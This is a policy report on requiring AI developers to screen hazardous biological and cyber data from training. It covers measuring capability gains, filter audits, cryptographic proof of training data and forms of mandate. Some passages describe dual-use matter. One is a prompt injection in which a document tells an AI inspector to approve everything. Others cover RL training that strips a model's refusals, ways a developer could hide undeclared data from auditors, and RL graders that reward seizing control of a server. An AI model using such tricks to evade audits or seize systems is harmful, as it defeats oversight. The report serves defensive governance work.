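Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model, one without a virology dataset and one with it, and runs a 500-question test separately on each. The copies score 40% and 43%, respectively. The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) for a score of *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 2.2 points for each copy. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(2.19² + 2.21²), or about 3.1 points.

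The 95% confidence interval for the gain therefore runs from about −3 to +9 points. The test can't show that the dataset improved the model, but it also can't rule out a gain three times the measured one.

The burden of proof therefore matters, because if a regulator had to prove a gain, a developer could protect itself by using a test too short to show one. It would be better to make the developer show that the gain is below the limit. With a limit of 5 points, the developer in this example would fail, because the gain could be as high as 9. If the scores stayed the same, the developer would have to test each model on about 4,700 questions to bring the top of the interval down to 5.

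Comparing the two models' answers question by question can make a test more precise. Suppose the model trained with the dataset gets 32 questions right that the other gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 17. The gain is still 3 points, but the standard error falls to about 1.4 and the interval runs from 0.3 to 5.7. That interval doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, and measuring those would require training several copies of each model. In practice, Wallace and colleagues report confidence intervals several percentage points wide on some of their tests, especially in cybersecurity.

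Even with a perfect test, a rule that checks each dataset separately could miss the combined effect of many. Suppose a rule allows each dataset to raise the score by up to 3 points, and a developer adds 20 datasets that raise it by 1 point each. Every dataset passes, but the score rises from 40% to 60%. The 500-question test would probably miss each 1-point increase, but it would easily detect the 20-point total, which is more than six times the standard error.

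Overlapping datasets cause a similar problem. If a model scores 40% with neither of two datasets and 50% with either or both, removing just one doesn't change the score. A developer that tested each dataset by removing only that one would conclude that both were harmless.

A rule could address both problems by requiring a comparison between a model trained on all the flagged data and one trained on none of it. The baseline should also stay fixed across releases, as it should between checks in a reinforcement-learning run. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if no single release adds much.

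### From test scores to real uplift

A gain on a proxy test may not help anyone make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt the tasks. They got safety training and objectives, but no protocols.

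The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

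So few people finished that Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish.

The trial is good evidence that high test scores can overstate how much a model helps a novice. Participants often couldn't get accurate answers about DNA assembly, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the trial is weak evidence that AI gives no uplift, because it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The models date from mid-2025, and much more capable ones now exist. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be suitable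 as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also gives a reason to be careful with expert judgement. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. They greatly overestimated both the success rates and the benefit of AI. They were judging whole models rather than documents, but a specialist faces much the same difficulty in judging whether one paper would help a novice.

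*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research should focus on uplift in people rather than on fixed tests of models. Uplift is the right quantity to care about, but a mandate couldn't require a human trial for every dataset. If 5% of novices succeeded with a model trained without the dataset and 10% with one trained on it, a trial would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Occasional large trials would be more useful for checking which proxy tests predict real uplift, and developers could then use those tests routinely.

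### Measuring what further training could add

The developer of an open-weight model also needs to know how dangerous the model could become after someone else trains it further. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss in August 2025 is a good example of how to measure this. Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

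On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it did better than the human experts, so testing only the released model would have been misleading.

For cybersecurity, the researchers gave the model a command line, a web browser and 264 hacking puzzles to practise on. Its score on harder puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four points. The researchers think the model's main weaknesses were general, such as poor time management, and that its original training was already meant to correct them.

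OpenAI compared the results with those of models that were already available. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the biology version did about as well as OpenAI's o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

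The comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, because OpenAI didn't give the other open-weight models the same extra training. But the test could have understated what an attacker might achieve, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and the researchers didn't put back the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

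A regulator could adapt this method to measure the effect of a dataset. The developer would train versions of a model with and without the data, give both the same worst-case training, and compare the results. If both then performed equally well, leaving the data out would have offered little protection against an attacker who could do that training. Repeating this for every dataset would be too expensive at the scale of attack OpenAI assumed, but it would suit major releases.

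### The companies' capability thresholds

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies describe dangerous levels of capability by what a model would let people do. These thresholds apply to a whole model. The OpenAI definitions below come from its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, and the Anthropic definitions come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
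| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help when connected to equipment |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
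| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences potentially as bad as COVID-19 or worse |

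Some definitions set the baseline at a fixed date. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a team would otherwise have only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, each new model could look safe because it was only slightly more helpful than the last.

But the definitions still use words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", which leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

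OpenAI applied its cybersecurity threshold to Astra in August 2026. Based on internal tests and expert assessments, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company slowed development until it had suitable safeguards. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

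Acting on "cannot rule out" was sensible, because waiting for proof would have meant continuing to train a model that was already past the threshold. But Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the policy while applying it. A company can change its own policy this way, but a law would need a more stable definition.

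Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original approach as "if-then" commitments, in which a model that passed a given capability level would trigger stricter safeguards. Since February 2026, the policy has instead recommended that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and special access for trusted users. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it suggests that third parties should decide which arguments are adequate.

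### Could developers apply a legal definition before training?

A workable definition could combine the subject of the data with their expected effect, because effect alone would be hard to judge before training and subject alone would often give the wrong answer. Data would count as material if they were on one of a short list of subjects, or if the developer had reasonable grounds to expect all its flagged data together to raise the model's score on a specified test by more than a set amount. The developer could show that data on a listed subject were harmless by training models of several sizes with and without them. Tests of the finished model would show whether the forecast had been right, and a developer that had underestimated the gain would have to use a larger safety margin next time.

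Developers have other ways to improve these forecasts. Under METR's template, companies estimate how much more training computation their models would need to pass its thresholds. The UK's AI Security Institute thinks that elicitation, drawing out everything a model can do, may be a cheap way to predict the abilities of later models. For example, a developer could give its current model the worst-case training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss and treat the resulting abilities as the minimum to expect from its next model.

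These forecasts would depend on assumptions that a regulator ought to see. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose requiring developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as that a proxy tracks the real task and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. They say many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well. A developer that can't justify them should have to assume a larger gain. Otherwise, it would benefit from knowing less about its own model.

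The perplexity limits that OpenAI has proposed would be less useful for defining "material". The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the scores in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) were calculated on parts of OpenAI's internal code that the company kept out of training. A model could learn a great deal about viruses without getting much better at predicting code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider different companies' scores directly comparable. A developer could use a perplexity limit to decide when to test more carefully, but not which data to remove.

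The numerical limit would be the hardest part of the definition to justify. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift to a novice is meaningful, and their trial doesn't show how many points on a biology test correspond to a real increase in someone's chance of success. A limit of 3 or 5 points would therefore be a policy choice, and regulators would need to revise it as trials with newer models showed which test scores mattered.

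## How could an outsider check that screening took place?

An auditor with enough access could already test a developer's filter and check that the developer ran it on the whole corpus. Nobody can yet prove that a leading model was trained only on the filtered data.

Each of these points needs its own check, because a developer could be right about one and wrong about another. Its filter might work as stated, but an engineer might have forgotten to run it on a late batch of scientific papers. Or the developer might filter all the data it declared and then finish training on an undeclared dataset.

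### Testing the filter with planted documents

An auditor can estimate a filter's recall by planting hazardous documents in the raw data. Suppose the auditor plants 200 documents that the developer has never seen. If the filter removes 190, its estimated recall is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%. The auditor could also plant harmless papers on neighbouring subjects, such as vaccine design, and count how many the filter wrongly removes.

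The developer must not be able to adjust the filter to the test. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in testing models. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the model, and the auditor then chooses the test. A filter audit could follow the same order, with a fingerprint covering the filter's code, keyword lists and cut-off score. Before training starts, the auditor would have to remove any planted documents that the filter missed. The auditor shouldn't reuse planted documents that the developer has seen.

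The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted documents resemble real ones. The method that Chen and colleagues found most accurate on synthetic documents didn't help when they filtered real ones. An auditor should therefore plant real documents in several languages and formats, and report recall for each kind. That requires a larger set, because if only 20 of the 200 documents are in Russian and the filter catches 19, its true recall in Russian could be as low as about 76%.

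### Did the developer filter the whole corpus?

The auditor can rerun the same filter on a random sample of the final corpus. It should flag nothing, because the developer should already have removed everything it flags. If the filter normally flags 1% of documents and the developer skipped 5% of the corpus, about 1 in 2,000 documents in the final corpus would be ones the filter should have removed, and a sample of 6,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Software can check a sample quickly, and an auditor could even rerun the filter on the whole corpus, since filtering added less than 1% to the computing for the Deep Ignorance models.

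Finding out how much hazardous material the filter missed is much harder. If a share *p* of the documents is hazardous, a random sample of *n* documents contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 document in 100,000 is hazardous, a sample of 4,000 has about a 96% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs to sample ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) documents, which is about 300,000 in this example.

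The last row of the table shows roughly what remains if a filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents in such a corpus. The reading times are based on one expert spending five minutes per document.

| Hazardous share | Chance that 4,000 documents include none | Documents needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 3,000 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67% | 30,000 | 14 months |
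| 1 in 100,000 | 96% | 300,000 | 12 years |
| 1 in 2 million | 99.8% | 6 million | 240 years |

A pass mark of 96% clean, like the one in China's hand check, can't show whether hazardous documents this rare were filtered out. It allows 160 bad documents in a sample of 4,000. An unfiltered corpus with 1 hazardous document in 100,000 is already 99.999% clean, so it would pass, as would one with a thousand times as many hazardous documents. Raising the pass mark wouldn't help much, because at 1 in 100,000 the sample would usually contain no hazardous documents.

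An auditor can do better by searching where hazardous documents are likely to be. Suppose 5,000 hazardous documents remain in a corpus of 9.9 billion, and the auditor's own classifier flags 0.1% of the corpus, including 4,000 of the 5,000. About 1 in 2,500 flagged documents would be hazardous, so experts would have to read about 7,400 of them for a 95% chance of finding a hazardous one, which would take one expert about four months. But if the auditor's classifier were trained on the same examples as the developer's, both would probably miss the same documents, and the experts might find nothing.

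### What LAION-5B shows about lists of known items

An auditor who already has a list of forbidden items doesn't need to sample. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used such lists to check LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to web images. Developers had used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

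The researchers checked for images of child abuse with tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints held by child-protection organisations. They didn't look at the images themselves, and AI Incident Database notes that most US institutions aren't legally allowed to, even to verify them. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team reported matches to the US clearing house for such material, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed them where possible.

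LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, responded that it had developed "rigorous filters" for illegal content and used them before release. 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats the possibility that the dataset contained such images. Despite the filtering, the dataset still contained items that were on existing lists. An outsider could discover this only because the dataset was public. Companies that train leading language models generally keep their training data private.

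LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Stanford had found, after matching the dataset against lists from its partners (LAION, 2024). The Decoder reports that many of the links were probably dead already, and that people with older copies could clean them by comparing the two versions. The removed links made up about 1 in 2.6 million of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries, so a random sample of 4,000 would almost certainly have contained none of them.

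Cleaning the dataset didn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce abuse images, and the company Runway ML took down an older version of Stable Diffusion, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

A government could keep a similar confidential list of weapons manuals and the most dangerous papers. A developer whose corpus contained any of these would have to explain why. But the list would catch only copies. PhotoDNA can recognise an image after small changes, whereas the list would miss a laboratory protocol that someone had translated or completely reworded, even if it was just as useful. A newly published method wouldn't be on the list, and neither would a set of harmless-looking papers that are dangerous only in combination.

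Thiel's team also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates, and outside organisations then verified them. The same approach would work for text, but the verifiers would need to be weapons specialists and would disagree more often.

### Tying a model to its training data

Screening a corpus is useless if the developer trains the model on different data. Checks for this usually start with a cryptographic commitment. Software computes a fingerprint of each document, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeating until one remains for the whole corpus. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If the developer publishes the final fingerprint before training, a corpus swapped in later won't match it. The developer can also prove that a particular document is in a corpus of 10 billion documents by revealing only about 34 other fingerprints.

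The developer can then keep a log of the training run. In the version *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes, each entry records the documents used, some test results and a fingerprint of the model's weights. An auditor checks that the documents match the committed corpus, that the chain of entries is unbroken and that the test results are consistent with the log. The auditor also compares the first and last fingerprints with the declared starting point and the finished model. This would catch most honest mistakes, such as the forgotten batch of papers, but a dishonest developer could still list one set of documents and train on another.

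Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced "Proof-of-Training-Data" to deal with this. The developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the data, the code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The auditor could in principle repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The researchers therefore proposed checks that need less computing power.

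One way to check is to make the developer derive its random numbers from a fingerprint of the dataset. These numbers set the model's initial weights and the order of the data, so changing a single character in the dataset would produce a completely different order. This makes it very hard to train on one dataset and later invent another that fits the same checkpoints.

Another check looks for a temporary drop in the model's error on documents it has just been trained on. The drop appears at the next checkpoint, and the auditor can look for it using 1% of the data. These checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the auditor reruns it and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

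In tests on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the memory check detected invented checkpoints and even small omissions from the declared data. It couldn't detect undeclared additions, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one stretch of training, the weights moved unusually far, so an auditor would know which stretch to rerun.

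But Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of data added during only a few stretches of training. This is a serious gap for a screening mandate, because the biothreat papers that restored much of the knowledge missing from the Deep Ignorance models came to about 300 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the original training data.

### Progress since 2023

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step and reruns a random 1% of them. The record includes a fingerprint of the weights that makes small hidden changes difficult. An auditor can ask whether the developer used a particular document. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, the system lengthened training by at most 19% and almost always detected data tampering on the scale that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

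How well this would work for hazardous data depends on how many steps the developer falsifies. If an auditor reruns 1% of steps, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. Suppose a developer trains on 10 million tokens per step and hides 300 million tokens of weapons research in 30 steps. The auditor would have a 26% chance of catching it. Rerunning 10% of steps would raise the chance to 96%, but would take about a tenth as much compute as the original run.

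Liu and Sharma's practical version also assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. That may be reasonable for the academic leaderboard the researchers built, but it is a lot to assume about a company with some of the world's best engineers and billions of dollars at stake.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove that assumption by letting a developer prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. But Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a single fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that speed, proving a 1,000-step fine-tuning job would take roughly 34 to 69 hours on one chip. A company that hosts fine-tuning might accept that delay for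 a few sensitive jobs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs that tie a job to both a committed dataset and a data policy.

Liang and colleagues call proving a full pretraining run this way prohibitively expensive, and instead prove how a committed model performs on a test. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations on a 512-token passage takes 131 seconds. A developer could use such a proof to show, without handing over the weights, that its model scored below a limit on a hazardous-knowledge test. But the developer would have to see the test questions, and the proof wouldn't show what data the model was trained on.

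Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic. In their June 2026 design, the developer publishes fingerprints of intermediate calculations during training, and auditor-controlled devices record traffic between the machines. The auditor then picks random steps for the developer to prove. The three researchers estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model and that a working version is about three years away.

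Nobody has implemented the design, and the researchers list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include many of the largest current models.

The design could also let a developer use a sample to prove that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of its data. The researchers suggest Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for sampling error. With this formula, estimating a share to within 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence requires about 18 billion documents, more than many corpora contain. If the sample contained no flagged documents, a formula suited to rare events would require only about 300,000.

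Reinforcement learning remains the largest gap, because Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to fix the data in advance, and a model in reinforcement learning produces much of its own data as it trains. A developer could commit to a list of environments and log each attempt, but an auditor would still have to rerun some of the training to check the log.

It is also hard to prove that nothing else went into the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats proving that a developer did not use a given dataset as an unsolved problem. It discusses membership inference, in which a tester tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular document, but the tester needs to know which document to check for.

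Comparing the released model's fingerprint with the last entry in the log would at least reveal changes made after that entry. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking that a data centre's other work isn't undeclared training of an advanced model. Neither check would help if the declared data included text generated by a model trained on unfiltered data, because that text could pass on dangerous knowledge.

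### Secrets, auditors and the list of dangerous documents

Choi and colleagues' method requires an auditor to see the data, weights and code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data and weights, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would keep the model's architecture private.

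Companies have objected to much less demanding requirements. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry comment on a draft of the EU's code of practice, asked the drafters to remove detailed information about how developers process data to address risks. It argued that readers could misinterpret the information because there is no standard way to report it. A regulator could fix that by writing a standard. The comment also opposed "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators. This concern is more substantial, because each additional person with full access could leak the weights.

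Web data also contain personal information and copyrighted works. Sending a copy to an auditor could create a new privacy or copyright problem, and a company might worry that the audit would produce evidence for a lawsuit.

A safer arrangement would have auditors work on the developer's premises, on computers disconnected from outside networks, and take away only the results. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses a similar arrangement, in which inspectors check random samples of records that the developer has already committed to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested that a trusted AI model could read the sensitive material and release only a harmless conclusion. It estimated that this was one to four years away and warned that the models would need better protection against jailbreaks. Otherwise, a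 developer could hide instructions in a document telling the AI inspector to approve everything.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover every calculation that depends on outside answers, such as an expert's opinion, unless each answer carries a cryptographic signature. Experts who review flagged documents should therefore sign every decision. The signature would show who made the decision, though the expert could still be wrong.

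An audit team would need people who understand weapons science, statistics and large-scale training, and many of those people already work for AI companies or want to. It would also need hardware to rerun parts of the training. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun part of the training itself and save checkpoints closer together, so the auditor would have less to repeat. If the developer chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have a good reason to overlook problems. A regulator could instead assign the auditors, set the sample sizes and supply the planted documents.

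An audit could create a list of everything a good weapons filter removed, which would save an attacker much of the work of assembling a training set. Replacing the text with ordinary fingerprints wouldn't be enough, because anyone with a large copy of the web could fingerprint every page and see which ones matched. Fingerprints that can only be computed with a secret key would prevent this matching as long as the key stayed secret.

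Cryptography might eventually let an agency compare its list with a developer's corpus without either side revealing much. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, presents a method for proving how much a trainer's dataset overlaps with another party's private records without showing the auditor the raw data. So far the method covers only linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than language models.

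The developer could avoid keeping a list by deleting everything the filter removed, but then nobody could check how much of it was harmless science. Keeping a random sample of the removed documents in encrypted storage would be a reasonable compromise. A sample of 10,000 documents is enough to measure the filter's precision, and it would be much less useful to a thief than the full collection.

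## What form could a mandate take, and what are the objections?

A mandate could require developers to disclose their screening, run a documented screening programme, meet fixed technical thresholds, or keep the finished model below a capability limit. It could also control hazardous data where scientists produce them, before any developer can train on them. The documented programme looks like the best starting point, because it can cover every stage of training and change as methods improve. But it also needs a capability test, because a developer could follow a weak plan fully and still produce a dangerous model.

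### Five forms of mandate

| Form | Who must act | What they file | What counts as a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer | A public statement of what it screened, how, and what it left unscreened | A missing or false statement | A developer can comply by stating that it screened nothing |
| Documented programme | The developer | A plan before training, results before release, and updates before later training | Having no plan, departing from it without recording why, or hiding a result | The developer may set itself an easy plan |
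| Fixed technical thresholds | The developer, and an auditor who runs the test | Test results, such as the filter's recall | Missing the required figure | A filter can pass and still miss rare or unfamiliar material |
| Capability limit | The developer | Capability tests of the finished model, including after further training if it will release the weights | Releasing a model above the limit | The developer learns the result only after paying for the training |
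| Control at source | Laboratories and databases that produce or hold the data | A classification of each new dataset, and records of who used it | Publishing restricted data or giving them to an unapproved user | Nobody can recall data that are already public |

A disclosure mandate would be the closest to existing law, since the EU and California already make developers publish some information about their training data. It would be cheap and would let researchers compare what different companies remove. It would improve safety only if customers, insurers or the press punished companies that screened very little.

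A documented programme would work much like California's rule that large developers must follow their own safety frameworks. Senate Bill 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. It would have required developers to submit safety plans and also to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). A screening law could combine the same two requirements, so that a developer with a careless plan couldn't defend itself by showing that it had followed the plan.

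A fixed threshold is easier to enforce, because everyone knows the pass mark in advance. For example, a law could require a filter to remove 95% of the hazardous documents that an auditor plants in the corpus. The law would also have to limit how many harmless documents the filter removes. The choice of measure matters more than the number. China's pass marks apply to the share of bad material left in the data, a measure that is almost useless for very rare documents.

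A capability limit best fits the purpose of a mandate. It lets a developer choose whether to use filtering, confine hazardous knowledge to a removable part of the model, or use a method not yet invented. But nobody has established what score on a proxy test corresponds to a real danger, so the limit would be partly a guess.

### One developer under a documented programme

Suppose a company intends to train a language model and offer it through its own servers. (The deadlines and figures in this example are hypothetical.) Three months before training, it files a plan that lists the hazardous subjects, describes the filter and its cut-off score, and specifies the tests for the finished model. The regulator has 30 days to object.

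As the data arrive, staff record the source, date and batch of each document, and which model generated any synthetic text. The company buys an archive of 3 million life-science papers, and the filter flags 6,000 of them. Specialists spend about 500 hours reading them all and put back the 4,500 they judge harmless. The company removes the other 1,500.

Halfway through pretraining, an engineer discovers that 200,000 papers from a late delivery were never filtered. The company screens them and finds 90 that it should have removed, but it has already trained the model on 40 of those. Returning to an earlier copy of the model would delay training by two weeks. The company removes the remaining 50, reports the mistake and adds more virology questions to the final test.

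The regulator could reasonably ask companies to correct an honest mistake like this and penalize only those that hide one. If every missed document counted as a breach, staff would have a strong incentive not to look for missed documents.

Before release, the company files its results. The filter caught 94% of the 200 hazardous documents an auditor had planted and wrongly removed 3% of the planted harmless papers. The model scored below the plan's limit on a test of hazardous biology. The public version of the filing omits the keyword list and the kinds of document the filter missed, because these would help someone evade the filter.

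Six months later, the company wants to use reinforcement learning to make the model better at repairing software. It has to update its plan first. It buys 400 RL environments from a contractor, but 12 arrive without a description of the grader. Reviewers inspect those 12 and find that 5 reward the model for taking control of a server. The company drops the 5 and trains on the rest.

The model's score on unseen attack tasks still rises from 24% to 33%, more than the 5-point increase the plan allows, so the company pauses the run. It could repeat the training without some of the environments, but it decides to keep the model and offer its security features only to vetted customers. It files the test results and the new restriction before release.

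The company has complied at every step, yet its model is better at attacking computers than before. If the plan had allowed a 20-point increase, the company wouldn't have had to pause. The regulator therefore needs the power to reject a plan, and enough technical staff to recognise a bad one.

### Controlling biological data at the source

Biological data are the most promising candidate for control at the source because producing them requires expensive laboratory work. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for data on pathogens. The levels depend on what an AI model could learn from the data and are unrelated to the similarly named safety levels for laboratories.

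| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Users must prove their identity |
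| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | The provider must approve each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening before access |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer that holds the data. They would bring their code to it, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers in England already use one, OpenSAFELY, to study medical records. Scientists could train models inside the environment, but if the training data were highly hazardous, they couldn't take the weights out, so nobody could publish them. These environments haven't yet handled large AI training runs, which would need much more computing power.

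Under the proposal, the US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules. The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting them, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover all scientists, whereas many US rules on research safety apply only to those with government grants.

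This approach has considerable support. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) traces it to a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers then endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of AI systems, according to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

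A shared classification would also help developers who already filter. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some make their best guess and leave out viral data altogether.

The proposal covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw what is already on the internet. Whether that is enough depends on which data are most hazardous. Bloomfield and colleagues assume these are functional data, meaning laboratory measurements that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. They argue that these traits are hard to predict from a genetic sequence alone. If they are right, controlling new measurements could keep dangerous abilities out of many future models.

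But they acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If sequences are enough, much of the hazardous material is already in public databases, and the controls would come too late. Maiwald and colleagues give some reason to worry, because public viral sequences were enough to restore what filtering had removed from their protein models. Those models were relatively weak on viruses, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much new functional data would improve a stronger model.

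*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author, raises a more practical criticism. Early studies of how spike protein mutations affected the coronavirus's ability to enter cells would probably have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

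Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. One objection, from the otherwise sympathetic blog post, is that a panel would have had to decide this before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. One solution would be to lift the restrictions automatically when health authorities confirm that a new virus is spreading between people, and let the Board reimpose them later. This would release sensitive data at a dangerous moment, but even a few weeks' delay could lead to many deaths.

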